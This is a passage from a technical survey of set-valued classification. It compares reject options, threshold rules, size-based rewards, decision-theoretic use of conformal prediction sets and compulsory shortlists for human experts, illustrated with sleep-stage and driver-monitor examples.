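|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.75 | {wake, N1} |
| B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | {wake, N1} |
| C | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 | {wake} |

Adding a second label increases the penalty by 0.25 here, and so does adding a third. When SCRIB minimises the rejection rate, only adding the second label increases the penalty.

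If no label reaches λ, Ha's rule returns the most probable one. At λ = 0.6 it returns "wake" for A and B, whereas a threshold rule without this fallback returns an empty set. Ha's rule can refuse an input only by listing every class.

Le Capitaine extends the derivation by assigning a gain to correct sets. If a correct set brings a gain of 1 and an error still brings a loss of 1, the two outcomes differ by 2, and the cut-off falls from 0.25 to 0.125. B then gets all three labels and C gets {wake, N1}.

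A fixed cut-off can separate labels that are almost tied. With probabilities of 0.50, 0.26 and 0.24, Ha's rule at λ = 0.25 keeps N1 and drops REM. Le Capitaine describes an alternative from Horiuchi, who found some results of Ha's rule undesirable. Horiuchi's rule takes labels in descending order of probability and stops at the first gap of at least a chosen size. With a gap of 0.25, A gets {wake, N1} and C gets {wake}. B has no gap that large, so it gets all three labels, as does the input with the near-tie. These sets arguably describe the inputs better than Ha's do. However, if the probabilities are right, Ha's rule gives the lowest error rate for any given average number of labels.

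Real classifiers only estimate the probabilities. In *Comparison of class-selective rejection rules for OCR*, Ha (1997) tested the rule on handwritten digits using a neural network's estimates. The rule still gave a better trade-off between the error rate and the number of labels returned than two rules of thumb.

### Limits on size or error

Few users could say how much to penalise each label in a set. Chzhen and colleagues compare four formulations that don't need this penalty, because they limit either the size of the sets or their error and minimise the other. The table applies each formulation to A, B and C, assuming that the three inputs are equally common.

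| What is limited | Limit in this example | Optimal rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each set | 2 labels | the 2 most probable labels | {wake, N1} | {wake, N1} | {wake, N1} |
| Average size | 5/3 labels | every label above one threshold | {wake, N1} | {wake, N1} | {wake} |
| Error at each input | 20% | the most probable labels until they total 80% | {wake, N1} | {wake, N1} | {wake, N1} |
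| Average error | 20% | every label above one threshold | {wake, N1} | {wake, N1} | {wake} |

Both limits on an average give Ha's rule, with λ computed from data. Under them, C can keep a single label that is wrong 30% of the time, because the sets for A and B are wrong only 4% and 20% of the time and the average is 18%. With a 20% limit on the error at each input, C needs a second label. With a 10% limit, B would need all three.

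The formulations also have different requirements for the classifier and the data. To return the two most probable labels, a classifier only has to rank the labels correctly. A limit on average size requires a threshold, which can be set with unlabelled examples because counting labels doesn't require knowing which one is true. A limit on average error requires labelled examples, and in tests by Chzhen and colleagues on ImageNet, it needed more of them before the threshold stabilized.

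The error at each input is the hardest to control. The rule for controlling it adds up probabilities, so those probabilities have to be right, and nobody can check the result directly because each photograph has only one label. Chzhen and colleagues instead measured the error within each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In some classes, the error exceeded the limit even after temperature scaling.

A strict limit on error at each input can also make the sets very long. On handwritten digits, Chzhen and colleagues reached a very low error with fewer than two labels on average, but on ImageNet a low limit led to sets of far more than ten. It also gave more errors on ImageNet than returning a fixed number of labels, for the same average size. On photographs of plants the two methods did equally well. A single threshold did at least as well as either on all three datasets, as expected in theory when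 success is measured by average error and average size. Someone with only a small screen for the candidates may still prefer a fixed number, or a threshold with a cap on the number of labels, which Chzhen and colleagues also consider.

### Rewards that fall with size

Ha's loss adds a penalty for every label in the set, whether or not the set is correct. Another approach rewards a set only if it contains the true label, and gives larger sets a smaller reward. Del Coz and colleagues borrowed their reward from the evaluation of search engines. In its simplest form, a correct set of s labels receives a reward of 2/(1 + s), which is 1 for one label, 0.67 for two and 0.50 for three.

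Mortier and colleagues treat such rewards in general. If the reward is g(s) when a set S of s labels contains the true label and zero otherwise, the expected reward is g(s) × P(S), where P(S) is the probability that S contains the true label. For any given size, the best set consists of the most probable labels. With 20 classes, a program therefore has to compare only 20 sets, one of each size, instead of all 1,048,575 non-empty sets. For most common rewards, it can add labels in order of probability and stop as soon as one lowers the expected reward.

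The most obvious reward is 1/s, so that a correct pair earns half as much as a correct single label. A common alternative is 1.6/s − 0.6/s². It gives 1 for one label, 0.65 for two and about 0.47 for three, and is known as u65 after its value for a pair. Mortier and colleagues also list 2.2/s − 1.2/s², or u80, which gives 1, 0.80 and 0.60. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) uses u65 and u80 as the two ends of a plausible range. The expected rewards for A, B and C are:

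| Input | Set | Probability correct | 1/s | u65 | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | {wake} | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A | {wake, N1} | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| B | {wake} | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | {wake, N1} | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| C | {wake} | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | {wake, N1} | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

The set of all three labels is always correct, so it earns 0.33 under 1/s, 0.47 under u65 and 0.60 under u80, but a smaller set always has a higher expected reward. Under 1/s, every input gets one label. Under u65, A and B get two and C gets one. Under u80, all three inputs get two. The probabilities are the same in each case, so whether A gets one label or two depends only on the choice of reward.

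Mortier and colleagues prove that, with a reward of 1/s, a larger set is never strictly better than the most probable label alone. The expected reward is P(S)/s, the average probability of the labels in the set, which cannot exceed the probability of the most probable label. They conclude that a useful reward must be higher than 1/s for every set with more than one label.

With these rewards, the threshold for adding a label depends on the probabilities of the other labels. Under the reward of del Coz and colleagues, a second label is worth adding only if it is more than half as probable as the first. If N1 has probability 0.30, it should be added when wake has probability 0.50, as in B, but not when wake has 0.70. Ha's rule at λ = 0.25 would include N1 in both cases.

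Mortier and colleagues also propose a reward that connects this view with SCRIB's. For K classes it is

g(s) = 1 − d × ((s − 1)/(K − 1))^b

where d is the deduction for listing every class and b determines how the deduction grows. Take d = 0.4. If b is 1, correct sets of one, two and three labels earn 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and the best set is {wake, N1} for all three inputs. As b approaches 0, the reward for two labels falls to 0.6 as well. The best output for A and B is then the set of all three labels, while C gets {wake}, which matches Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.4. Once two labels earn no more than three, leaving one out gains nothing, as with the ECGs that SCRIB rejected.

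### How much a correct pair is worth

Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2011) argue in *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* that a set of s labels containing the true one should score more than 1/s. They first derive 1/s from a betting game in which a bookmaker accepts bets only on single labels and pays 1 for a correct one. A classifier with a correct set can bet on one of its s labels at random and win 1/s of the time, whichever of them is true, so the set is worth at least 1/s.

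Zaffalon and colleagues then compare two physicians. One always lists every possible disease, and the other names a single disease at random. With n diseases, both earn an average reward of 1/n. They argue that the first physician is still worth more to anyone who dislikes risk, because the first physician's reward is the same every time, while the second's is usually 0 and occasionally 1. How much more depends on the person. For problems with two classes, they consider a reward of 0.6 to 0.8 reasonable for a correct pair and choose 0.65.

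This argument weakens when the same person faces many cases. A patient cares about one diagnosis, but someone who makes many trades a day cares mostly about the total, where good and bad luck average out. Zaffalon and colleagues show that the first physician's advantage shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate. If only the total number of correct stages in a night's recording matters, dislike of risk gives little reason to score a pair above 1/s. Any extra value would have to come from what a technician can do with the two candidates.

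The exact value can also decide which classifier looks better. Zaffalon and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with a set-valued version on a dataset of chess endgames with two possible outcomes. When the set-valued version returned both outcomes, the ordinary one was right between 59% and 65% of the time, depending on the amount of training data. The set-valued version scored slightly higher when a correct pair was worth 0.65, but the ordinary one would have scored higher if a pair had been worth 0.60.

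Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, propose showing the user the outputs of two classifiers, one more cautious than the other, on the same small group of cases and asking which the user prefers. Suppose the less cautious classifier gives a correct single label in 80% of cases, while the more cautious one does so in 65% and gives a correct pair in another 20%. The two are equally good if a correct pair is worth 0.75, since 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.80. A user who prefers the more cautious classifier values a correct pair at more than 0.75, which rules out u65. Each answer halves the range of possible values. For the three sleep inputs, A should get two labels if a correct pair is worth more than about 0.52, B if it is worth more than about 0.63, and C if it is worth more than about 0.78.

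The procedure assumes that the user has one stable value for a pair of labels and that only the number of labels matters. Lopes de Souza and colleagues themselves doubt the second assumption. If the true class is a car, a user may prefer a set of three vehicles to a smaller set with a car and an animal. They also note that a user may prefer a large wrong set to a single wrong label, because its size is a sign that the output is unreliable, but rewards of this kind give both outputs zero.

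Such rewards also treat all errors as equally bad. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) notes that rewards based on set size are quick to optimise, but that no known version stays as quick while treating some errors as worse than others.

### Choosing an action from a set

Another way to value a set is by the decisions it supports. Suppose a monitor in a lorry classifies the driver's state every 30 seconds, and the losses from each action are as follows:

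| Action | Wake | N1 | REM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Sound an alarm | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Stop the lorry | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The earlier conformal sets with 90% coverage were {wake, N1} for A and C and all three labels for B. A cautious monitor chooses the action whose worst loss within the set is smallest. For {wake, N1} the worst losses are 8, 3 and 6, so it sounds the alarm for A and C. For all three labels they are 10, 7 and 6, so it stops the lorry for B. Neither decision requires finding out the driver's exact state.

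Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) proved in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that this rule is optimal for someone who knows the coverage of the sets but has no other reliable information about the probabilities. This person wants a ceiling on the loss for each input. The ceilings must hold at least 90% of the time overall and be as low as possible on average. For A the ceiling would be 3. Among all rules that use only the sets, choosing the smallest worst loss gives the best guarantee that holds for every distribution of the data that fits the stated coverage.

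The guarantee holds on average over inputs, like the coverage it depends on. For the earlier input whose single label {wake} was wrong 32% of the time, the rule would do nothing and guarantee a loss of 0, and that guarantee would also fail 32% of the time.

Caution can also raise the average loss. If B's scores are the true class probabilities, the expected loss is 3.5 for the alarm and 4.4 for stopping the lorry, yet the rule selects stopping. Someone who wants the lowest average loss should choose the alarm, but can't tell this from the set alone. Kiyani and colleagues accept that such a person should use calibrated probabilities to decide. Their case for sets applies to people who want a limit on their losses that holds with high probability.

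Kiyani and colleagues show that the best sets for this purpose depend on the losses and need not come from a threshold. In the lorry example, once the action is to sound the alarm, a set that contains wake already has a worst loss of 3, so adding N1, with a loss of 2, does not raise it, however improbable N1 is. In tests on medical diagnosis and recommendations, sets designed around the losses gave better guaranteed results than sets from other conformal methods, including the threshold rule of Sadinle and colleagues.

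The rule ignores everything outside the set, which is dangerous if one of the excluded labels would be catastrophic. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, therefore minimise the expected loss in the worst case. If the set may miss the true label with probability α, the quantity to minimise for each action is

worst loss inside + α × max(0, worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

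For {wake, N1} with α at 0.10, the alarm scores 3 + 0.1 × (7 − 3) = 3.4 and is still the best action. If sounding the alarm during REM would make the driver swerve, with a loss of 100, the alarm scores 3 + 0.1 × 97 = 12.7, and the monitor should instead stop the lorry, which scores 6. Under the rule of Kiyani and colleagues, the monitor would still sound the alarm.

To derive this formula, Wang and Dobriban assume that the set has the stated coverage at every input, which is generally impossible to guarantee. In practice, they use sets that have this coverage on average and rely on experiments to show that the rule still helps. Their rule made fewer critical mistakes than the rule of Kiyani and colleagues, which seems more cautious, and the improvement was largest where errors outside the set were very harmful.

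Both results require someone to write down the losses in advance. They also assume that the action does not affect the true label, as Zheng and Jin (2026) point out in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*. This assumption holds when the label is the driver's present state, but not when it is the driver's state a minute later, since an alarm might wake the driver. It also fails when a doctor chooses a treatment by predicting how the patient will respond. Zheng and Jin use a separate set of possible outcomes for each action. The coverage has to hold for the outcome of whichever action the rule chooses. 90% coverage for each action's set is not enough, because the rule might tend to pick an action in just those cases where its set is wrong.

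## The view that a set is a shortlist for an expert

In many systems, a person chooses the final label. Some researchers judge label sets for these systems only by how often the person picks the correct label from the set. Coverage and average set size then matter only through their effect on that choice. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, also require the expert to pick a label from the set, even if a label outside it looks right.

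They impose this condition because an expert who can choose whether to follow a suggested label has to work out when the system is reliable, and an expert who trusts it in the wrong cases may do worse than without it. Researchers have studied how the classifier's confidence, or an explanation of its prediction, affects trust, but it remains unclear how to prevent misplaced trust. With a compulsory shortlist, the expert only has to choose among the labels on it. Straitouri and colleagues compare this to systems that stop pilots from taking certain actions, and they accept that an expert should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances.

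Under SCRIB, a person sees only the inputs whose sets have several labels. Here the expert sees every input, but a set with one label leaves the expert no choice, so the classifier in effect decides the label.

### Tuning the coverage to the expert

An expert who must choose from a shortlist will always be wrong when the shortlist omits the true label. The expert's accuracy is therefore the coverage (the share of cases where the shortlist includes the true label) multiplied by the expert's accuracy on those cases.

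Suppose an expert is right 60% of the time when choosing from all labels, and 80% of the time when choosing from a shortlist that contains the true label. The expert's accuracy with shortlists is then 0.8 times the coverage, so shortlists improve accuracy only if coverage exceeds 75%. At 90% coverage, accuracy is 72%.

Higher coverage is not always better, because it requires longer lists, which make the choice harder. With illustrative figures for the same expert:

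| Coverage | Correct when the list contains the truth | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88% | 70% |
| 90% | 80% | 72% |
| 98% | 68% | 67% |
| 100%, all labels listed | 60% | 60% |

Straitouri and colleagues look for the best row of such a table. They build the sets by split conformal prediction, where the cut-off is one of the calibration scores, so 1,000 calibration examples allow at most 1,000 cut-offs. They estimate the expert's accuracy for each cut-off and keep the one with the highest estimate.

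The estimate requires a model of how the expert chooses. The model is built from the expert's confusion matrix, which records how often the expert gives each label to each true class when all labels are available. Under the model, when a label is removed, its share goes to the remaining labels in proportion to their own shares. This is a form of multinomial logit, a standard model of choice. If a technician labels true N1 stretches as wake 30% of the time, N1 50% and REM 20%, the model predicts that the technician will pick N1 from {wake, N1} with probability 0.50/0.80, or about 63%, and from {N1, REM} with probability 0.50/0.70, or about 71%.

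In simulations, this design helped most when the classifier was accurate. With ten labels, a simulated expert who was right half the time reached 68% with a classifier that was also right half the time, and 93% with one that was right 90% of the time. An expert who was right 90% of the time did no better or worse with a classifier that was right 30% of the time. For a test on small photographs, Straitouri and colleagues built a simulated expert from the answers of real people, who were right 94.7% of the time. With a classifier that was right 92.8% of the time on its own, this expert reached 98.7%, compared with 96.7% using lists of the best fixed length.

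These tests used a simulated expert instead of real ones, so they probably overstate how well the system works. The simulated expert's choice depends only on the true class and the shortlist, so a blurred photograph that misleads the classifier is no harder for it than a sharp one. Real people often struggle with the same pictures as classifiers do.

### Compulsory and optional shortlists compared

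*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested the idea on 2,751 participants recruited online, who gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 photographs with added visual noise. Each photograph belonged to one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, bicycle or oven. On their own, participants were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%.

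For each photograph, the researchers computed every shortlist that any cut-off could produce and turned each one into a multiple-choice question. In the compulsory version, participants had to choose a label from the shortlist. In the optional version, they were encouraged to do so but could also select "Other" and name any other category. If a shortlist was empty, participants in both versions could choose from all 16 categories.

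Participants were more accurate with the compulsory version at every cut-off that gave competitive results. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain this by counting answers in the optional version. Participants could choose the true label there even when the shortlist lacked it, but they did so consistently less often than they chose a wrong label when the shortlist contained the true one.

This explanation is incomplete. Some of the participants who answered wrongly must have picked another label from the shortlist, a mistake that the compulsory version also allows. An explanation of the difference in accuracy must count only those who left a correct shortlist and would otherwise have chosen correctly from it. The compulsory version was more accurate whether or not this explanation holds, but the participants were online workers naming familiar objects. A specialist might be better at noticing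 that the right diagnosis is missing from the shortlist.

The study also presented a way to tune the cut-off without a model of the expert. It assumes counterfactual monotonicity, meaning that someone who finds the truth on a long list would also have found it on any shorter list that still contained it, and someone who misses it on a short list would also have missed it on a longer one. The system can then infer from a single answer what would have happened under many other cut-offs, so it needs far fewer answers to learn the best one. This cut-off gave higher accuracy than the one from the 2022 method.

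Nobody can check this assumption directly, because a person can see a picture for the first time only once. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez checked a weaker version, that people do better on average with shorter lists that contain the correct label, and found that it held except on very easy pictures. When they scrambled the data to break the assumption on every picture, the cut-off they found was only 3.8% less accurate than the best one.

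Another test with people replaced labels with actions. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 participants play a game about containing a wildfire. At each step an AI agent scored the burning tiles, and the player could pick only tiles with scores close enough to the best one. With the right degree of narrowing, players did about 30% better than players without help and over 2% better than the AI agent alone. The agent was far better than unaided players, so letting it play alone could have produced most of the 30% improvement, and the evidence that the players contributed something is the 2% improvement over the agent.

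### Labels that people confuse

A conformal shortlist contains the labels that the classifier ranks highest. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can be a poor choice, because people may mistake a highly ranked wrong label for the correct one.

Take input B, with true class probabilities of 0.50 for wake, 0.30 for N1 and 0.20 for REM. Suppose that a technician labels true wake stretches as wake 60% of the time and N1 40%, and labels true N1 stretches as N1 or wake equally often, but always recognises REM and never sees it where it is absent. The multinomial logit model then gives these results:

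| Shortlist | Correct if truly wake | Correct if truly N1 | Correct if truly REM | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {wake} | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| {wake, N1} | 60% | 50% | 0% | 45% |
| {wake, N1, REM} | 60% | 50% | 100% | 65% |
| {wake, REM} | 100% | 0% | 100% | 70% |

A conformal method that ranks labels by probability can return any of the first three lists but never {wake, REM}, because N1 ranks above REM. The best list has only 70% coverage, while the list of all three stages has 100%, so coverage is a poor guide to how well a person will choose. SCRIB's explanation of doubt also requires reading a set as the probable labels, and a set built to help a person choose can't be read that way.

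De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best shortlist is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every problem unless P = NP. Their proof uses a case in which all labels are equally probable and people confuse some pairs of labels but never others. The best shortlist is then the largest group of labels that people never confuse with one another. Finding that group is the maximum clique problem, a well-known hard problem in graph theory. Even an approximate answer is hard to guarantee. The difficulty matters mainly when there are many labels, since with 16 a computer can try all 65,535 non-empty sets.

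For larger problems they propose a greedy method:

1. Rank the labels by the classifier's probabilities.
2. Consider only the top k labels, starting with k = 1. Begin with an empty list and add whichever label gives the highest estimated accuracy, using the expert's confusion matrix. Continue until all k labels are on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 for every k up to the total number of labels.
4. Return the list with the highest estimated accuracy of all those met along the way.

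For B, the method starts with {wake}, at 50% accuracy. Adding N1 would lower accuracy to 45% and adding REM would raise it to 70%, so the method adds REM. Adding N1 after that would lower accuracy to 65%, so the method returns {wake, REM}. Each round ends with the top k labels, the same list a conformal method would return at that length. The greedy method therefore never does worse than a conformal method with the same ranking, as long as the estimates are right.

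The greedy method can still miss the best list. A list with one label has an estimated accuracy equal to that label's probability, so the method always adds the most probable label first and never removes it. In De Toni and colleagues' example against conformal prediction, the most probable label is the one people confuse with the other two. Leaving it out gives an accuracy of 60%, while the best conformal list and the greedy method both give 49%.

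Such cases seem to have been rare in their experiments, where the greedy method matched an exhaustive search. All the experts were simulated. With ten labels, a classifier that was right 70% of the time and an expert who was right 38% of the time, the greedy lists raised the expert's accuracy to 78%, compared with 73% for the best conformal lists. With 50 labels and similar abilities, accuracy was 82% with the greedy lists and 73% with the best conformal lists. The greedy lists were two to three times less likely to contain both the true label and the one most often mistaken for it.

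On the noisy photographs the gains were much smaller. The greedy and conformal lists tied at 95.7% for the least noisy pictures, and for the noisiest the greedy lists reached 87.4% and the conformal lists 86.0%. The greedy method was also given the exact model that generated the simulated expert's choices, an advantage it would lack in practice. When De Toni and colleagues compared that model with the answers from the 2023 study, it followed the same trend across cut-offs but tended to overestimate people's accuracy.

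### Several experts

*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) extends the compulsory shortlist to a group of experts. Each expert first labels the input, choosing from all classes. The program then finds the label on the shortlist that best fits these first answers, given each expert's confusion matrix, and keeps only the experts whose answers support it. Those experts choose again from the shortlist, and a majority vote determines the final label.

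Paat and Shen used confusion matrices of real people to simulate the final choices. On small photographs, the method reached 98.5% accuracy with five simulated experts and a classifier that was 96.3% accurate. A single simulated expert who had to choose from a shortlist reached 97.7%, and an earlier method that combined five experts' answers with the classifier's probabilities, without a shortlist, reached 97.9%. The shortlist and the selection of experts added about half a percentage point over that earlier method. The method assumes that experts err independently, so it would probably gain less from colleagues who find the same pictures hard. It also saves no labour, since everyone has to answer before the program decides whom to ask again.

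### Rare classes

A shortlist that the expert must choose from is especially risky for rare classes. In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) study two collections of plant and animal photographs, with 1,081 and 8,142 species, many of which have only a few pictures. A standard conformal method can reach 90% coverage overall and still regularly omit the correct species when it is rare. The rare species include many threatened plants.

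The obvious remedy is a separate cut-off for each species, but a species with fewer than nine calibration pictures must then appear on every list to get a 90% guarantee. With thousands of species, this makes the lists too long to be useful. One of two compromises that Ding and colleagues offer is to set each species' cut-off between the one calculated from that species alone and the one calculated from all species. This lowers the guaranteed coverage from 90% to 80%, although actual coverage stayed close to 90% in their tests.

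The other divides each label's probability by how common the label is and applies a single cut-off to the resulting values. If a common species has a probability of 0.30 and makes up 10% of the pictures, its value is 3. A rare species with a probability of 0.02 that makes up 0.1% of the pictures has a value of 20, so it goes on the list first. If the probabilities are exact, this gives the highest coverage, averaged equally over species, for a given average list length. Users can also give extra weight to species they especially want to find, such as endangered ones.

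How much less useful a longer list is depends on who reads it. Ding and colleagues simulated two extreme users. One recognises the right species whenever it is listed, so only coverage matters. The other picks from the list at random, so a list of s species that contains the right one is worth 1/s, the same value that Zaffalon and colleagues derived from a betting game. The multinomial logit model lies between these extremes, because it allows the expert to be misled more easily by some wrong labels than by others.

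### When the truth is missing

The main objection to a compulsory shortlist is that an expert who knows the answer may be unable to give it. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) take up this objection themselves in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. They say a system causes counterfactual harm when someone who would have been right alone is wrong because of it.

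Average accuracy does not show such cases. Suppose the expert whose accuracy rises from 60% to 72% at 90% coverage would have been right without the shortlist in 30% of the cases where it omits the true label. Those cases are 10% of the total, so the shortlist turns 3% of all answers from right to wrong. It must then turn 15% from wrong to right for accuracy to rise by 12 points.

The designers respond by limiting how often this harm happens. Under counterfactual monotonicity, it happens exactly when the expert's own answer is correct and the shortlist omits it. The designers can therefore estimate the harm from answers that experts gave without the system, before anyone uses it. They then allow only cut-offs that keep the expected harm below a chosen limit, such as 1% or 5% of cases.

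Limiting harm can lower accuracy. On the noisy photographs, every cut-off that removed any labels caused some harm, and a limit of 1% ruled out the cut-offs that gave simulated experts the highest accuracy. Real participants' answers showed the same conflict between accuracy and harm. If only the weaker, checkable form of monotonicity holds, the designers can still calculate a range for the harm, but it is often wide.

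A limit on average harm also does not control how the harm is distributed. For input B, the shortlist {wake, REM} improves accuracy because with it the technician labels every true wake stretch correctly. But the technician also mislabels every true N1 stretch, half of which they would have labelled correctly alone. If such inputs are uncommon, the average harm can stay within its limit while falling almost entirely on N1. Straitouri and colleagues raise a similar concern about demographic groups and leave it to future work.

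## When label sets built from thresholds are optimal

SCRIB, Ha's rule and the simplest conformal method all include a label when its score reaches a threshold. The main argument for this design is a theorem about average set size, which Lin and colleagues adapted from Sadinle and colleagues. Sadinle and colleagues credit a similar result to *From conformal to probabilistic prediction* (Vovk, Petej and Fedorova, 2014).

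Let H* be a rule that includes class k whenever its true class probability is above a threshold tₖ. The rule's miscoverage in class k, αₖ(H*), is the share of inputs truly in class k whose set leaves k out. The theorem compares H* with any other rule H′:

if αₖ(H′) ≤ αₖ(H*) for every class k, then H* has an average set size no larger than that of H′.

Suppose the thresholds miss 5% of true wake stretches, 20% of true N1 stretches and 10% of true REM stretches. Any rule whose miss rate is no higher for any stage then returns at least as many labels on average. The theorem holds for every choice of thresholds, so each choice is optimal for the miss rates it produces.

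### The proof, one class at a time

Average set size is the sum, over all classes, of the probability that the set includes that class. Since a set can hold any combination of labels, the decision about N1 does not restrict the decision about REM. We can therefore decide separately for each class which inputs should have that label in their sets.

Each question is a hypothesis test. The hypothesis is that the stage is N1, and leaving N1 out of the set rejects it. The Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933 identifies the best test for a given rate of false rejections. It ranks inputs by their likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed features if the stage is N1 divided by their probability if it is not. If p is the true class probability of N1 for an input and π is the share of N1 in the data, Bayes' theorem gives

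likelihood ratio = (1 − π)/π × p/(1 − p).

This rises whenever p rises, so a threshold on p does the same job as a threshold on the ratio.

A small example shows why the ranking matters. Inputs A, B and C have N1 probabilities of 0.46, 0.30 and 0.20. If they are equally common and a rule includes N1 for two of them, it has three options:

| N1 included for | True N1 stretches covered | Other stretches whose set includes N1 |
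|---|---|---|
| A and B | 79% | 61% |
| A and C | 69% | 66% |
| B and C | 52% | 74% |

A threshold of 0.25 gives the first row, which is better than the others in both columns.

The general proof is short. For each input, let h* be 1 if the threshold rule includes N1 and 0 if it does not, and define h′ in the same way for the other rule. Then (h* − h′)(p − t) is never negative, because h* is 1 where p is above t and 0 elsewhere. Averaging over inputs gives

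average of p × h* − average of p × h′ ≥ t × (average of h* − average of h′).

The average of p × h* is the probability that the stage is N1 and the set contains it. If the other rule covers at least as many true N1 stretches, the left side is zero or negative. If the threshold is also positive, the threshold rule includes N1 no more often than the other rule. Summing this result over all classes proves the theorem.

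Both versions of the SCRIB paper print the theorem with a two-way arrow, but the proof in Lin and colleagues' appendix covers only the forward direction, and the reverse is false. The reverse would mean that any rule with larger sets on average than the threshold rule has equal or lower miscoverage in every class. With a shared threshold of 0.25, A and B get {wake, N1} and C gets {wake}, an average of 1.67 labels. A rule that always returns {N1, REM} averages 2 labels but misses every wake stretch. The forward direction does imply that a rule with smaller sets on average must miss at least one class more often.

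Lin and colleagues cite the theorem to support their claim that SCRIB's rejected sets contain no unnecessary labels. The claim holds only for the level of miscoverage that the thresholds produce. On the ECGs, low thresholds gave the rejected sets almost no miscoverage, which requires long lists, and nearly every rejected set listed all four classes. But the user had asked for a limit on accepted-label error, which does not require low miscoverage in the rejected sets.

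### LABEL's thresholds

Sadinle and colleagues apply the theorem in a method called LABEL (least ambiguous with bounded error levels), which limits miscoverage in each class. To limit miscoverage of N1 to 10%, LABEL collects the N1 scores of the calibration examples that are truly N1 and chooses a threshold with about a tenth of them below it.

The guarantee is exact for finite data because of the ranking argument behind split conformal prediction, and it holds separately for each class. With 19 true N1 examples, the threshold is the second-lowest N1 score.

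Unlike SCRIB, LABEL needs no search, because the miscoverage of N1 depends only on the N1 threshold. Lin and colleagues show that SCRIB's search would separate into one simple problem per class if it had LABEL's goal.

LABEL can also limit miscoverage over all classes together. The optimal rule then uses one threshold for every class, as the simple conformal method does. Sadinle and colleagues warn that a single threshold can neglect a rare class. In their example, 95% of inputs belong to one class. The only feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −1 in that class and on 1 in the other. A threshold of 0.5 always returns the more probable class. It covers about 96% of inputs overall, and no rule with that coverage has smaller sets, but it covers only about 32% of the rare class.

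LABEL's sets can be much smaller than those of a reject option that lists every label when it rejects. Sadinle and colleagues compared the two on handwritten digits, with both at 98% coverage. LABEL returned 1.27 labels on average and the reject option returned 2.09, because each rejection counted as ten labels.

### Conditions

The theorem uses true class probabilities, which nobody knows exactly. Lin and colleagues point out that the scores only need to rank inputs correctly within each class. If one stretch is more likely to be N1 than another, its N1 score must be higher. The scores can be too high or too low if this order is right, because each class's threshold can be set to match their scale. A single threshold for all classes also requires scores to be comparable between classes, such as wake and N1.

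Ordinary overconfidence can change even the order in which a single class's scores rank the inputs. Suppose two inputs have true class probabilities of (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). A network that squares these probabilities and rescales the results to sum to 1 gives the first class a score of about 0.51 for the first input and 0.63 for the second. This reverses their order, although each input keeps the same top label. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 0.5 has the same effect, and a temperature of 2 would undo it.

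Lin and colleagues consider calibration a separate problem because SCRIB can run on any scores, calibrated or not. But with three or more classes, calibrating the scores first can change which inputs pass a threshold and bring the label sets closer to the optimum. Temperature scaling never changes the order of inputs by score when there are only two classes.

Ties can also prevent a threshold from giving exactly the target coverage. Suppose A, B and C are the only possible inputs, and the goal is to cover 90% of true N1 stretches. Including N1 for A and B covers 79%, and adding C covers 100%. To reach exactly 90%, a rule must include N1 for C about half the time, at random. Sadinle and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that no large group of inputs has a score exactly at the threshold. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (2025) instead lets a rule include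 each label with some probability. Miscoverage and average set size are both linear in these probabilities, so the same optimisation method can limit either and minimise the other. However, two identical recordings can then receive different sets, which Chzhen and colleagues list as a disadvantage of randomised conformal methods.

In practice, both the scores and the thresholds are estimated from data. Sadinle and colleagues proved that LABEL's sets approach the optimal ones as the data grow, if the estimated probabilities become accurate for every input and the scores are neither too crowded nor too sparse near the thresholds. If the estimates are poor, the sets still reach their target coverage but are larger than necessary.

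The theorem also allows empty sets, which count as zero labels and so add less to the average set size than single-label sets do. On a classic dataset of 150 irises from three species, a coverage target of 98% for each species gave thresholds of 0.999, 0.585 and 0.660, which leave some possible flowers without a label. If a user forbids empty sets, finding the smallest sets is generally hard. Filling each empty set with one label from an ordinary classifier gives an average size that exceeds the minimum by at most the share of sets that were empty. With two classes, this method achieves the minimum.

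Minimizing average set size can be a poor way to choose labels for an empty set. In another example by Sadinle and colleagues, with three overlapping classes and a coverage target of 80%, some inputs that get an empty set are almost equally likely to belong to any of the three classes. Coverage is already high enough, so adding any single label, even an arbitrary one, keeps the average set size at its minimum of one. But a person would want to see several candidates for these inputs.

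### Why the theorem does not cover rejection

The theorem concerns average set size and miscoverage. SCRIB usually minimises the rejection rate and limits the error of accepted labels, and thresholds can be a poor choice for both goals.

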